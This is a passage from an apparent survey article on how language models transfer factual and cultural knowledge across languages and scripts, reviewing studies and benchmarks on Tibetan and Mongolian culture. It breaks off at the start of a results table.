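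Cultural facts and invented ones both contain unfamiliar names. Parallel sentences can link common words such as "barley", but few will contain "tsampa" or the name of a local festival. The invented facts may therefore represent the hardest part of a cultural question fairly well. Gaber and colleagues also repeated their main experiments with facts about people who had common first and last names. Scores were again low for English and Arabic in their own scripts (1.3%) and higher with the mapping (8.7%).

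### Names in large reasoning models

Bandarkar and colleagues looked for a script barrier in five much larger models, with 30 to 235 billion parameters, that wrote out their reasoning before answering. They used ECLeKTic, which has the same questions in 12 languages, and MultiLoKo, a test of local knowledge in 31 languages. Each question had a source language, the language in which the fact was most likely to appear.

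They fitted a regression, an equation that estimates how much each of several factors contributes to a correct answer. The factors included the model, the source language and the model's score on a reading test in the language of the question. Others were whether the two languages were the same, belonged to the same family or shared a script.

When the question and the fact's source shared a script, the probability of a correct answer rose by 12.1 percentage points on ECLeKTic and 13.3 on MultiLoKo. Once script was controlled for, a shared language family or even the same language made no statistically significant difference. For a fact from a Spanish source, a model that read Spanish, Indonesian and Korean equally well would do about as well in Indonesian as in Spanish, but roughly 12 points worse in Korean.

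These results are correlational. Most same-script pairs in ECLeKTic use the Latin alphabet, so the advantage may partly reflect the amount of text in that alphabet and how much its languages borrow from one another. Translation could also add to the gap. A rare name may have several spellings in another script, and even a person who knew the fact might not recognize the name. Bandarkar and colleagues acknowledge this problem with their regression.

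They tested the role of names directly by giving three of the models a hint, which was an opening sentence for their reasoning that included the question's key name in its original language. They compared the results with those from a similar opening that left the name out. Including the name raised ECLeKTic accuracy by an average of 2.1 points on questions that crossed scripts and 0.5 points on the others, which shrank the gap between the two kinds of question from about 6.5 points to 5. Recognizing names would therefore explain about a quarter of the gap in these models, though the hint may not have helped with every name.

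The researchers also trained two models on several hundred examples to consider which original name an unfamiliar spelling might stand for. The examples taught this way of reasoning, not the facts in the tests. With 387 examples, Qwen3-30B-A3B improved from 18.1% to 18.9% on ECLeKTic and from 25.6% to 26.0% on MultiLoKo. Bandarkar and colleagues report larger gains for questions that crossed scripts and for low-resource languages. The overall gains are so small that only repeating the training could show whether they are reliable.

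### The celebrity questions again

Shared spelling may also explain the bridged runs' 20% advantage in the celebrity test, because the names and answers stayed in Latin letters. Zhang and colleagues attribute this advantage to frequency. The questions covered nationality, date and place of birth, occupation and education, so apart from the names and answers, a model needed to understand only a handful of short phrases, such as "was born in", which parallel sentences could easily teach. To answer a question about Tibetan customs, by contrast, the model had to connect the subject, the answer and everything between them. The celebrity result shows that parallel sentences can help a model use English facts when the names stay the same, but it is much weaker evidence that they help with cultural facts whose names change script.

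The mixture of scripts may itself have favored the bridged runs. The researchers had removed Latin letters from the Chinese and Tibetan text, so only the bridged documents contained both scripts. A model from the unbridged run had no practice continuing a Tibetan sentence with an English name. It may have handled these questions badly, even when it knew the answer, because they looked so unlike its training text.

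Zhang and colleagues also don't give separate results for each language, so the average doesn't show whether bridging helped in Tibetan as much as in Korean. If it did, the Tibetan parallel sentences must have taught the model to use some English knowledge in Tibetan, and the weak result on cultural questions would need another explanation. Nor do they specify whether "20% higher" means 20 percentage points (from 30% to 50%) or a fifth more correct answers (from 30% to 36%). Spelling the names in each language's own script would be a better test, but the researchers considered it too much work.

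### What differs between Korean and Tibetan

The lack of shared tokens may have weakened transfer from English to all four languages, but this lack was about the same for each, so it cannot have caused the contrast between them.

Token splitting does follow the contrast, since Tibetan and Mongolian questions take more than five times as many tokens as their English versions. It might also help explain why knowledge passed more visibly into English. To answer a Tibetan question, the model must process long strings of fragments and compare answers that average nearly 15 tokens each. It doesn't have to do this when the question is in English, even if it learned the fact from Tibetan text.

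The clearest evidence on splitting comes from *Alignment without Transfer*, in which von Rad, Stenetorp and Lu (2026) trained 39 models with one billion parameters and varied only the tokenizer. The models learned English, German, French, Arabic or Chinese, alone or paired with English. Each tokenizer had about 64,000 entries, but one covered 419 languages, while others covered 20, five or two.

With more entries for a language, the model's internal representations of a sentence and its translation were more similar, especially in the early layers. The two languages also shared more of the units used to recall facts. To measure this, von Rad and colleagues switched off the 100 units most important for a fact in one language and observed how much this damaged recall in the other. After subtracting the damage caused by switching off units for unrelated facts, they compared the result with the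 effect of switching off the other language's own units. For Arabic, the ratio rose from 0.10 with the 419-language tokenizer to 0.33 with the two-language one. It rose from 0.34 to 0.56 for French but changed little for Chinese.

Yet better tokenizers, which split text into larger pieces, did not make English text more useful for learning the other language. The researchers compared how well models predicted text in each language with and without English in their training data. Whichever tokenizer the models used, adding English helped French the most, barely helped German, and slightly worsened predictions in Arabic and Chinese, the two languages with non-Latin scripts.

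This makes it less likely that splitting alone held back Tibetan and Mongolian, but doesn't rule it out. Predicting text is a different task from answering questions about facts, and the measurements of shared recall point the other way. Those measurements covered only facts the model already got right in both languages, so they don't show whether less splitting would have let the model transfer more facts. Von Rad and colleagues trained each model once and studied no low-resource language.

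The accuracies in the four-language experiment are also evidence against a simple version of the explanation. Mongolian had the longest questions, yet its models answered up to about 40% of them correctly, compared with 27% for Korean. The question sets differ in difficulty, but heavy splitting clearly did not prevent the models from answering Mongolian questions. The splitting could still have made Mongolian words harder to link to English ones.

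Researchers could test this by training a Korean model with a tokenizer that splits every Korean character into bytes, as happens with Tibetan, while keeping the text and translations the same. If transfer from English then shrank but accuracy on facts learned from Korean text did not fall much, splitting would be a likely cause of the contrast. Training the same model again with the original tokenizer on fewer Korean sentences would show how much of the loss came from having less training text.

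## Is the knowledge missing, or stored but hard to reach?

A model that gives a wrong answer to a question in Tibetan may never have learned the fact, may have stored it but fail to retrieve it in Tibetan, or may have misinterpreted the question. More English text about Tibetan culture would help if the fact is missing, but not if the model can't process the question.

Researchers can try to tell these cases apart by changing how they ask. The table shows what to expect in each case.

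| Change | Fact never learned | Fact stored but not recalled | Question not understood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask in English | Still wrong | Often right, if the fact came from English text | Right, if the model can recall the fact in English |
| Add a hint, such as a related fact | Little change | Often right | Little change, unless the hint is in a language the model reads |
| Ask many times | Right only as often as guessing | The right answer keeps turning up | Answers have little to do with the question |
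| Add a passage in the same language that states the answer | Right | Right | Still wrong |

Giving a model a Tibetan passage that contains the answer separates a reading failure from a recall failure, because a model that reads Tibetan can find the answer there even if it never learned the fact. Asking in English can fix both failures, so it doesn't show which one occurred. A wrong answer in English also doesn't prove that the fact is missing, because the model may have learned it from Tibetan text and be able to recall it only in Tibetan.

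### Storage and recall

Calderon and colleagues tested whether a model had stored a fact by giving it the Wikipedia passage in which the fact appears, cut off just before the answer. The model then either completed the sentence or answered a question about it. If more than half of its answers on either task were right, the researchers counted the fact as stored. They counted it as known only if the model passed four questions without the passage, two of which asked for the subject instead of the usual answer.

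The strongest models had stored 95% to 98% of 2,150 facts, but they failed to recall 26% to 34% of the facts without reasoning first, and 11% to 12% even when they could reason before answering. In small models, many facts were missing altogether. Gemma 3 with one billion parameters had failed to store 85% of the facts, compared with 23% for the version with 27 billion.

Part of the gap between storage and recall comes from the definitions, because a fact counts as stored if the model passes either of two tasks, but as known only if it passes all four. A model with an independent 90% chance of passing each task would seem to have stored 99% of the facts but to know only 66%. The effect of reasoning is better evidence of a recall problem. In models trained to reason, reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but not recalled directly, and at most 20% of those they had not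 stored.

In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) asked each question up to 100 times, with reasoning switched on and off, and found that reasoning brought out right answers that otherwise hardly ever appeared. Extra computation explains some of this effect. When they replaced the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the repeated words "Let me think", its accuracy on one test rose from 20.6% to 26.2%.

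Related facts also helped. Without reasoning, the model named the wrong man as the tenth king of Nepal. It correctly named Birendra when given a list of facts from its own reasoning, which included the earlier kings but not the answer. But a model can also invent such facts. On the same test, 41% of answers were right when all the facts in the reasoning were correct, and 26% were right when at least one was false. Some of this gap arises because hard questions produce both more false facts and more wrong answers, but a smaller gap remained between answers to the same question.

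The two studies show that large models often fail to recall facts they have stored. Neither study compared languages, so they don't show that a change of language causes the failure.

### Separating language skill from access to culture

*The Masked Advantage* (Zhang, Fei and colleagues, 2026) examines whether English or the local language gives better access to local facts. The study, by a different group from the one behind the four-language experiment, tested 79 models in Arabic, Bengali, Chinese, Dutch, French, Greek, Hindi, Japanese, Korean, Nepali, Persian, Polish and Telugu.

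In each language, the models answered 2,058 general questions that required no local knowledge and between 73 and 1,000 cultural questions taken from regional tests. They also answered every question in English.

They analyzed the answers with a Rasch model, a formula from educational testing that separates a test taker's ability $\theta$ from a question's difficulty $b$:

$$P(\text{correct})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-b)}}$$

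When ability equals difficulty, the chance of a right answer is 50%. Each additional point of ability multiplies the odds by about 2.7. The researchers estimated a separate ability for each model, language and type of question, but gave a question the same difficulty in both languages. They then calculated

$$\text{skill gap}=\theta_{\text{general, local}}-\theta_{\text{general, English}}$$

$$\text{cultural gap}=\theta_{\text{cultural, local}}-\theta_{\text{cultural, English}}$$

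$$\text{access advantage}=\text{cultural gap}-\text{skill gap}$$

The skill gap measures how much worse a model does in the local language when culture is irrelevant. Subtracting it from the cultural gap is meant to leave only the difference in access to local facts. The table gives the averages for languages grouped by how many digital resources they have. Small mismatches come from rounding.

| Languages | Skill gap | Cultural gap | Access advantage |
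|---|---|---|---|
| Telugu, Nepali | −1.22 | −0.27 | 0.95 |
| Bengali, Greek | −0.95 | −0.26 | 0.70 |
| Hindi, Persian, Korean, Polish, Dutch | −0.76 | −0.07 | 0.68 |
| Arabic, Japanese, Chinese, French | −0.54 | +0.22 | 0.77 |

For Telugu and Nepali, the calculation is −0.27 − (−1.22) = 0.95. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of answering a cultural question correctly in English. If switching to the local language hurt performance as much as it does on general questions, the chance would fall to 54%. With the measured cultural gap, it falls only to 75%. The model still does better in English, but by much less than its weak Telugu or Nepali would suggest.

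The access advantage was positive in 98% of model-language pairs. Zhang, Fei and colleagues conclude that the local language usually gives better access to local culture, but that models' weak skill in the language hides this in the raw scores. A plausible reason is that text in the local language states these facts more often and in the words a question in that language uses. Models built in China fit this explanation, with an advantage of 1.44 in Chinese compared with 0.74 for other models.

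### What the subtraction assumes

Giving a question the same difficulty in both languages assumes that translation doesn't make it harder. The general questions were originally in English and the cultural ones in the local language, so any harm from translation lowers measured ability in the local language for the skill gap and in English for the cultural gap. Both effects increase the access advantage, so if translation lowers measured ability by $c$ in each case, it adds $2c$ to the advantage.

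A loss of about 0.48 from translation would therefore produce the whole advantage in Telugu and Nepali, and would cut a model's chance of a right answer from 80% to 71%. An average loss that large seems unlikely, because native speakers rated the English versions of the cultural questions and the researchers kept only those with the top rating. A smaller loss could still explain part of the advantage, because even an accurate translation may spell a local name in an unfamiliar way or no longer resemble the text the model learned the fact from.

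Guessing causes another distortion, because the Rasch model assumes that a very weak test taker scores close to zero. On a four-option test, a very weak language model scores about 25% by guessing. Suppose switching to the local language cuts the odds of knowing an answer by the same factor for both types of question. Knowledge might fall from 70% to 50% on general questions and from 30% to 16% on harder cultural ones. With lucky guesses included, accuracy falls from 77.5% to 62.5% on general questions and from 47.5% to 36.6% on cultural ones. The subtraction then gives an access advantage of 0.28, although the local language gives no better access to cultural knowledge.

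To limit such problems, the researchers excluded models that scored 35% or less on any set of questions. This makes the estimates more reliable but removes the models that read a language worst. The Korean and Tibetan models in the four-language experiment would not have qualified. The researchers also didn't test Tibetan or Mongolian, so the large advantage in Telugu and Nepali may not hold for them.

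### Two checks on the local advantage

*INCLUDE-2.0* (Romanou, Grandury and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test that avoids the problem of opposite translations. It contains more than 220,000 questions collected in 91 languages, all of which were then translated into English. It separates general questions from "region-embedded" ones, which cover facts found mainly in local sources, such as facts about folk practices or traditional instruments. The next table repeats the subtraction with the paper's average accuracies. A positive number in the middle columns means models did better in the original language than in English.

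| Model | General questions | Region-embedded questions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | +2.7 points | +9.1 points | 6.4 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +1.0 | +6.2 | 5.2 |
| Gemma 4-31B | −1.2 | +6.0 | 7.2 |
| Qwen 3-8B | −9.6 | −3.2 | 6.4 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | −16.3 | −5.9 | 10.4 |

The local advantage remains when every translation runs in the same direction. Translating the name of a folk practice may be harder than translating a physics question, so translation could still explain some of the difference. Llama's result is the least reliable because the model scored only 29.5% on the region-embedded questions in the original languages, not far above guessing.

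*Disentangling Language and Culture for Evaluating Multilingual Large Language Models* (Ying, Tang and colleagues, 2025) used short written answers, which largely removes the problem of guessing. The study varied the language of a question separately from the culture it was about, asking, for example, about American and Chinese preschools in both English and Chinese. On average, the eight models scored 8.8 points higher in Chinese than in English on questions about Chinese culture, and 15.7 points higher in Indonesian than in English on questions about Indonesian culture. On the equivalent questions for Persian, they scored 0.95 points lower in Persian than in English.

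The researchers also examined the internals of two smaller models, neither of which showed a local-language advantage in Sundanese, a language of western Java. A local language may therefore give better access to stored knowledge only once a model reads that language reasonably well.

### Local answers that a model does not give by default

Sometimes a model has learned a local fact but doesn't apply it. GPT-4o answered "orange" when asked in Japanese what color a pumpkin is, but "green" when the question mentioned Japan. In *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (2025), Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues studied this in English, French, Russian, Turkish and Bengali by giving models an American and a local answer to choose from, with and without a sentence such as "I live in Turkey".

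Naming the country greatly increased the share of local answers, and even adding a single local word, such as the name of a dish, removed much of the difference. The researchers then tried to get the same effect without changing the question. They averaged a model's internal numbers over questions that named the country, subtracted the average over questions that did not, and added the result $v$ to the model's internal state $h$ while it answered:

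$$h'=h+\alpha v$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. In the nine-billion-parameter Gemma 2, the change raised the share of local answers to the Russian questions from 55% to 74%, compared with 86% when the question named the country. The added numbers contain no answers to particular questions, so the local associations must already have been in the model.

With only two options, though, a model could succeed by avoiding the American one. Results also improved somewhat when the options came from several cultures. The finding applies to questions that don't specify a culture, so the model has to assume one. Many questions in the four-language experiment do specify it, with phrases such as "In the Tibetan calendar", so assuming the wrong culture probably explains little of the weak transfer into Tibetan.

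### Asking the same question many times

Piratla, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance*, argue that models lose confidence when the language changes, rather than losing access to the fact. In their account, a model chooses answer $y$ with probability

$$P(y)\propto e^{\alpha z_y}$$

where $z_y$ is its preference for that answer and $\alpha$ determines how strongly it follows its preferences. If only $\alpha$ falls in another language, the right answer becomes less likely but stays ahead. For example, halving $\alpha$ turns probabilities of 80%, 10% and 10% into 59%, 21% and 21%. Taking the most common of many answers would then recover the right one. If the preferences themselves change, a wrong answer may lead, and asking again won't help.

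Researchers asked five large models each question ten times. When they combined the answers, the results closely matched across languages for about 90% of the questions in ECLeKTic, the 12-language test based on Wikipedia articles, and for 95% in a multiple-choice test. They conclude that variation in the answers causes most of the gap between languages.

But these are percentages of all questions, including those answered correctly in both languages. Gemini 2.5 Flash got 59.9% right in the language of the Wikipedia article and 49.0% in the other languages. The 10% of questions without a close match could therefore account for much of this 11-point gap.

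Questions whose answer is a year provide better evidence. On these, combining answers raised accuracy in the other languages enough that the remaining gap was no longer statistically significant for three of four models. But they make up only 18% of ECLeKTic, or about 70 different facts, so a moderate gap could go undetected.

When Piratla and colleagues also added translations of the question in five other languages, the share of questions GPT-5 answered correctly in both languages rose from 50.9% to 54.8% overall. It fell from 46.6% to 31.0% for Hebrew and Indonesian, their examples of low-resource languages, though this comparison used few questions. Both languages have far more text than Tibetan, and the researchers warn that their analysis may not apply to languages poorly represented in training.

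Variable answers are compatible with a recall problem, since a model that retrieves a stored fact on only six attempts out of ten will vary in its answers, and combining them will usually help. Names seem to account for much of the difficulty. Restoring their original spelling recovered 60% to 70% of the loss in Gemini 2.0 models, a much larger effect than the name hints had in the experiment by Bandarkar and colleagues.

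### Languages a model reads well and languages it barely reads

For Korean and Chinese, unreliable recall explains much of the error large models make when they switch languages. In *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (2026), models explored a fact through other languages before answering. Accuracy on ECLeKTic rose from 29.9% to 45.1% in Korean and from 36.7% to 53.9% in Chinese. The models had no outside source, so many of the new correct answers must have come from facts they had already stored. Some facts are still missing, and Romanou and colleagues found that the questions models got wrong in both the original language and English were concentrated in particular countries.

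In low-resource languages, it is harder to tell whether a model failed to recall a fact or failed to understand the question. *NaijaFacts* (Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on the same official statistics about Nigeria, Britain and the United States. Average accuracy on the British questions fell from 49% in English to 28% in Yorùbá, a major Nigerian language, so the models had stored many facts that they could not use in Yorùbá.

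The models mostly lacked the Nigerian statistics. Even in English, average accuracy was only 20%. Letting models answer in English when the question was in Yorùbá added just 1.9 points, so writing the answer in Yorùbá was not the main obstacle. But they still had to read the question in Yorùbá, and the result doesn't separate poor reading from poor recall. Statistics may also be unusually hard to learn, since one leading model got 96% right on a separate set of English-language questions about African culture.

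Some of the loss occurs because models understand text less well in other languages than in English. *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap* (2026) gave models the information they needed in the language being tested. They still scored an average of 0.077 lower than in English across 16 languages, and the loss tended to be larger in languages with fewer resources. However, most of this loss also appeared in Portuguese, a well-resourced language, where it was only about 0.016 smaller than the average.

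There is also little sign of a large hidden store of knowledge in low-resource languages. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) compared models' underlying knowledge of grammar with what they could state when asked. Knowledge that they had but could not state appeared mainly in high-resource languages. Grammar differs from culture, but this result is a reason not to assume that a model with poor Tibetan has learned many facts from Tibetan text that it can't express.

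For languages a model can barely process, poor comprehension and missing facts are therefore more likely explanations than unreliable recall alone. Missing facts were certainly a large part of the problem for the small models in the four-language experiment. Their English scores, corrected for guessing, imply that they had learned only about 8% to 17% of the facts. A much larger model may have learned most of them from English, in which case translating a Tibetan or Mongolian question into English would avoid the comprehension problem.

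## How well do current models know Tibetan and Mongolian culture?

The best models gave partly right answers when researchers asked them in Tibetan about Tibetan customs, but mostly failed when asked in the traditional Mongolian script about Mongolian customs. The newest models in the tests below date from about the first half of 2026, so later ones may do better.

### Customs in Tibetan and traditional Mongolian

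In *Diversity in Unity, Theory in Practice*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested 14 general-purpose models in Tibetan, Uyghur and traditional-script Mongolian. Their test, CMiLBench, includes a separate culture score based on 282 open questions per language, on subjects such as marriage customs and farming tools. A Gemini model drafted the questions from digitized material about each culture, and experts in each language corrected them.

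Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash graded the answers from 0 to 5. The grades reflected factual accuracy, completeness, use of language, depth and whether an answer had an insider's perspective, so a score of 48 out of 100 doesn't mean that 48% of the facts were right.

The general-knowledge scores below come from 1,500 multiple-choice questions that Li and colleagues translated from CMMLU, a Chinese exam-style test. Random guessing would get about 25% right. The last row shows the averages of the individual scores.

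| Model | Tibetan culture | General knowledge in Tibetan | Mongolian culture | General knowledge in Mongolian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48.2 | 56.5% | 15.8 | 32.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 42.9 | 81.9% | 14.9 | 71.0% |
| GLM-4-Plus | 32.4 | 32.7% | 0.4 | 26.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 29.6 | 33.1% | 1.0 | 26.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 17.6 | 43.3% | 1.7 | 28.6% |
| Qwen3-Max | 14.8 | 40.7% | 6.4 | 31.0% |
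| Average of all 14 | 17.3 | 36.1% | 4.2 | 30.9% |

Most of these models probably failed the Mongolian culture questions because they could barely read them. GPT-5.1, for example, did little better than guessing on general-knowledge questions in Mongolian. Bayarsaikhan and colleagues found a similar weakness when they had an older model, GPT-4.1, translate traditional-script Mongolian into English. It scored 2.8 on BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with a reference translation, and 14.1 when it first converted the text to Cyrillic in several steps. They also report that Gemini 3 Pro's API flagged text in the traditional script as harmful.

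Gemini 3 Flash got 71% of the general questions right in the same script, so poor reading doesn't explain its low culture score. It could also write Mongolian to some extent, scoring 52 on other open tasks such as reasoning and giving advice. On 1,500 multiple-choice questions about specialized subjects, including traditional medicine and regional history, it got 56.7% right in Mongolian and 53.1% in Tibetan. The two sets cover different facts, so they may differ in difficulty. But Gemini may know more about Mongolian culture than its open answers suggest, and be better at recognizing a right answer than at producing one.

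The two models that graded the answers were also tested, and they took the top two places on culture in Tibetan and Mongolian. They ranked the models in the same order, but they could share a bias. On 450 answers that human experts also graded, the correlation between human and model grades was 0.77, and over 84% of the grades were within one point of each other (20 points on the table's scale). The grades are good enough to show that Claude did better in Tibetan than in Mongolian, but probably not that it knew more about Tibetan culture than Gemini did.

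Li and colleagues report that models scored 11 to 14 points lower on tasks about minority cultures than on translated tasks. Some of this difference arises because the two groups contain different kinds of task. Between the two multiple-choice sets, the average gap is 4.5 points in Tibetan and 3.3 in Mongolian. The average gap is small because most models scored near chance on both sets. Gemini, the best model, scored 29 points lower on the specialized questions than on general knowledge in Tibetan, and 14 points lower in Mongolian.

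### Tibetan medicine

*TreeProbe* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives newer models a harder test on one part of Tibetan culture, its medicine. It has 4,719 questions in Tibetan about 467 diseases, based on the *Four Tantras*, the founding text of Tibetan medicine. Of these, 3,289 are multiple choice, with one right answer and three wrong ones, which come from Tibetan medicine, Chinese medicine and modern biomedicine. The biomedical answer is wrong in the Tibetan system but may be sound by biomedical standards.

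Qwen3.5 had the highest average of six models, at 60.6% without seeing a solved example. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 59.9%, GPT-5.4 58.1% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 40.6%. Models did better on questions about treatment than on those about diagnosis or the causes of disease. GPT-5.4 scored 91% on questions about daily habits but identified only 31% of diseases correctly. Zhang, Li and colleagues suggest that treatment questions are easier because they share vocabulary and procedures with other medical traditions.

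On the open questions, most models scored above 0.8 out of 1 for the quality of their Tibetan, but between 0.2 and 0.5 for accuracy and other aspects of content. GPT-5.4 graded the answers. Its grades agreed only modestly with those of Tibetan medicine experts, who also agreed only modestly with one another.

The researchers argue that models drift toward outside medical systems when they make mistakes. Ignoring a small correction for zero counts, their measure is

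$$\log\frac{\text{wrong answers from Chinese medicine or biomedicine}}{\text{wrong answers from Tibetan medicine}}$$

They interpret any value above zero as drift. But two of the three wrong options come from outside systems, so a model that chose among the three at random would score log 2, or 0.69 with natural logarithms. The measured values run from about 0.48 to 0.91, which with natural logarithms means that 62% to 71% of the errors came from outside systems. Random choices would give 67%, so these values are little evidence of drift.

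A second experiment gives somewhat better evidence. It used only treatment questions that a model had already answered correctly, and offered the right answer from each of the three systems. Four models chose the Tibetan answer again 72% to 85% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 about 58% and DeepSeek-V3.2 50%. Some switching is expected, because a model may have guessed its first answer correctly. Correcting Claude's overall score for guessing suggests that about half of its right answers were lucky guesses.

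### From below chance to 82% in Tibetan

*TLUE* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2025), the first large test of language models in Tibetan, consists of about 11,500 general-knowledge questions translated from CMMLU and a similar number of translated safety questions. Nine of 13 models got fewer than 25% of the general questions right, which is below chance. The test covers what a Chinese exam would, rather than knowledge of Tibetan culture.

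TLUE counts missing and invalid answers as wrong, so a score far below chance, such as Qwen2.5-7B's 1.8%, is mostly a sign that the model didn't give valid answers.

CMiLBench's general questions also come from CMMLU, so comparing results on the two tests gives a measure of progress. The measure is rough because the tests use different selections and translations of the questions.

| Model in TLUE | Score | Model in CMiLBench | Score |
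|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 30.1% | Gemini 3 Flash | 81.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 34.0% | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 56.5% |
| GPT-4o | 16.0% | GPT-5.1 | 43.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 29.5% | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 33.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 23.7% | Llama 3.1 70B | 31.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.5% | Llama 3.1 8B | 26.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.8% | Qwen2.5-7B | 27.6% |

The last three models are the same in both tests, yet their scores rose by 8 to 26 points. Differences in the questions, instructions or scoring must have caused this, and may also explain part of the other models' rise. These differences can't explain Gemini's 82%, which is far above chance. Some general-purpose models clearly learned to read Tibetan much better between the two tests.

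In *TFD*, Huang, Gao and colleagues (2025) later used TLUE to test models built for Tibetan, but compared them with the same older general-purpose models. The TLUE results are therefore a poor guide to what current models can do.

### Fifty questions in Mongolian

*Left Behind* (Beibitkhan, 2026) reports much better results in Mongolian than Li and colleagues found. Its Mongolian questions were probably in Cyrillic, since the paper does not mention the traditional script. The test has 50 questions, with human-translated versions in English, Kazakh and Mongolian. There are ten each on general facts, reasoning, technical subjects, Kazakh culture and Mongolian culture.

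Eight models answered every question in five ways: in English, directly in Kazakh and Mongolian, and in each of those two languages by way of English. Claude Sonnet 4.5 helped grade the 2,000 answers against an answer sheet, with up to two points each for accuracy, fluency and completeness. The total scores were 90.7% in English, 76.9% in Kazakh and 74.0% in Mongolian.

Aya Expanse accounts for much of the gap. It scored 82.3% in English but 15.7% in Kazakh and 4.7% in Mongolian. In the Kazakh test, it often wrote in Kyrgyz instead. The row that excludes Aya Expanse in the next table is calculated from the group averages.

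| Models | English | Mongolian | Mongolian by way of English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five trained mainly on English | 92.2% | 87.3% | 86.7% |
| Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91.2% | 75.3% | 79.7% |
| Aya Expanse | 82.3% | 4.7% | 4.3% |
| All eight | 90.7% | 74.0% | 74.6% |
| All except Aya Expanse | 91.9% | 83.9% | 84.7% |

Without Aya Expanse, the gap between English and Mongolian falls from 16.7 points to 8. For the five models trained mainly on English, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, the gap is about 5 points, equivalent to scoring zero on two or three more questions out of 50.

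Beibitkhan describes Aya Expanse as a model for more than 100 languages, but supports this with a paper about a different model, Aya. It is therefore unclear whether the developer of Aya Expanse meant it to handle Kazakh or Mongolian. If not, its failure is no evidence about models built to cover those languages.

Aya Expanse also accounts for nearly all the loss of fluency. The eight models' average fluency score in Mongolian was 87.5%, but Aya's total was so low that the other seven must have averaged at least 98%. Average accuracy across all eight was lower, at 62.7% in Mongolian and 78.5% in English.

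Answering by way of English helped some models and slightly hurt others. Each model was instructed in Mongolian to translate the question into English, answer it in English and translate the answer back. Qwen3 and DeepSeek gained 4.3 points on average, while the five models trained mainly on English lost 0.7. Average accuracy rose by 2.1 points, but the total score rose by only 0.6 because fluency fell slightly. Since each model did its own translating, it could still misinterpret the Mongolian question. A separate, better translation system might help more.

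The test is small, and Beibitkhan worked alone, using a model for much of the grading. That model belongs to the same family as one of the models tested. More importantly for cultural knowledge, the paper gives no separate score for the ten questions about Mongolian culture, so a model with a total of 87% could have done well on arithmetic and poorly on Mongolian customs.

### What remains untested

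Two other tests cover these languages but focus mainly on language skills or general knowledge. MiLiC-Eval, from the same group as the four-language experiment, has nine tasks, such as understanding words and reading passages. *MM-Eval* (2024) tests grammar, meaning, knowledge and reasoning in Cyrillic Mongolian.

| Test | Language and script | Subject | Separate culture score |
|---|---|---|---|
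| CMiLBench | Tibetan, traditional Mongolian | Culture, general knowledge, reading, safety | Yes |
| TreeProbe | Tibetan | Tibetan medicine | Medicine only |
| TLUE | Tibetan | Translated general knowledge, safety | No |
| MiLiC-Eval | Tibetan, traditional Mongolian | Mainly basic language skills | No |
| MM-Eval | Cyrillic Mongolian | Language, knowledge, reasoning | No |
| Beibitkhan's test | Mongolian, probably Cyrillic | Mostly general, ten questions on Mongolian culture | No |

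None of these tests gives a separate score for Mongolian culture in Cyrillic, Mongolia's main script. None uses the same cultural questions in both scripts either, so it isn't known how much of the failure in the traditional script would disappear in Cyrillic.

*Global PIQA*, the test of everyday knowledge in more than 100 languages, shows why good average scores can't fill these gaps. Some models get over 90% right on average, but the paper's main text discusses no result for Tibetan or Mongolian. In some languages, even the best model does much worse on local questions than on translated ones about everyday physical reasoning. In Lingala, a language of Central Africa, the best scores were 92% on the translated questions and 72% on the local ones. The translated questions have four options and the local ones only two, so the scores corrected for guessing are 89% and 44%. A model that reads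 Tibetan well could also be weak on local knowledge.

Even a complete set of cultural tests would not measure transfer in a finished commercial model. Companies rarely publish the text they train their models on, so outside researchers can't tell whether a correct answer in Tibetan came from English, Tibetan or Chinese text.

Li and colleagues found that models tended to do better in languages with more text in two large public collections. But they compared only three languages, and even a perfect match between two rankings of three languages would occur by chance one time in six. More text could help a model understand the language, teach it facts directly or strengthen its links with other languages, and the scores don't separate these effects.

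## What helps a model learn the culture of a low-resource language?

Training on text written in the language itself is the best-supported method, but the direct evidence comes from Japanese, which has far more text than Tibetan or Mongolian. Researchers have also tried strengthening the links between languages, converting the script, and supplying documents along with the question. Most tests of these methods in low-resource languages use questions translated from English or reading tasks, so they can show that a model has become better at the language but not that it has learned the culture.

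### More Tibetan text

In *From Curated Data to Scalable Models*, Yang, Pan and colleagues (2025) assembled the 72-gigabyte Tibetan collection mentioned earlier and used it to continue training Qwen2.5-7B, a general-purpose model with seven billion parameters.

| Source of the text | Gigabytes |
|---|---|
| Private archives, mainly books and classical works | 41.1 |
| Machine translations into Tibetan, with their originals | 17.5 |
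| Existing open collections | 9.5 |
| Pages from 55 Tibetan websites | 4.2 |

A second breakdown in the same paper lists only 7.5 gigabytes as books and 64.8 as web pages, which is hard to reconcile with the first, so it is unclear how much of the collection deals with everyday life.

The researchers first added Tibetan entries to the model's vocabulary. A token then covered about four Tibetan characters on average, compared with 0.7 in the newer Qwen3-8B. They trained the model on 8.5 billion Tibetan tokens, mixed with about 15 billion each of English and Chinese so that it would not forget those languages. They then trained it on longer documents and on examples of instructions with good answers.

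The Tibetan-trained model was also the basis for a larger mixture-of-experts model. Every other layer of the larger model has 16 copies of one component, called experts, and the model sends each token to two of them. It has about 50 billion parameters but uses 10 billion for any one token. Its training text included 2.2 billion extra tokens, mostly from Tibetan PDF documents and Chinese texts on Tibetan subjects.

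| Test in Tibetan | Guessing | Original model | After Tibetan training | Larger model, after instruction training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
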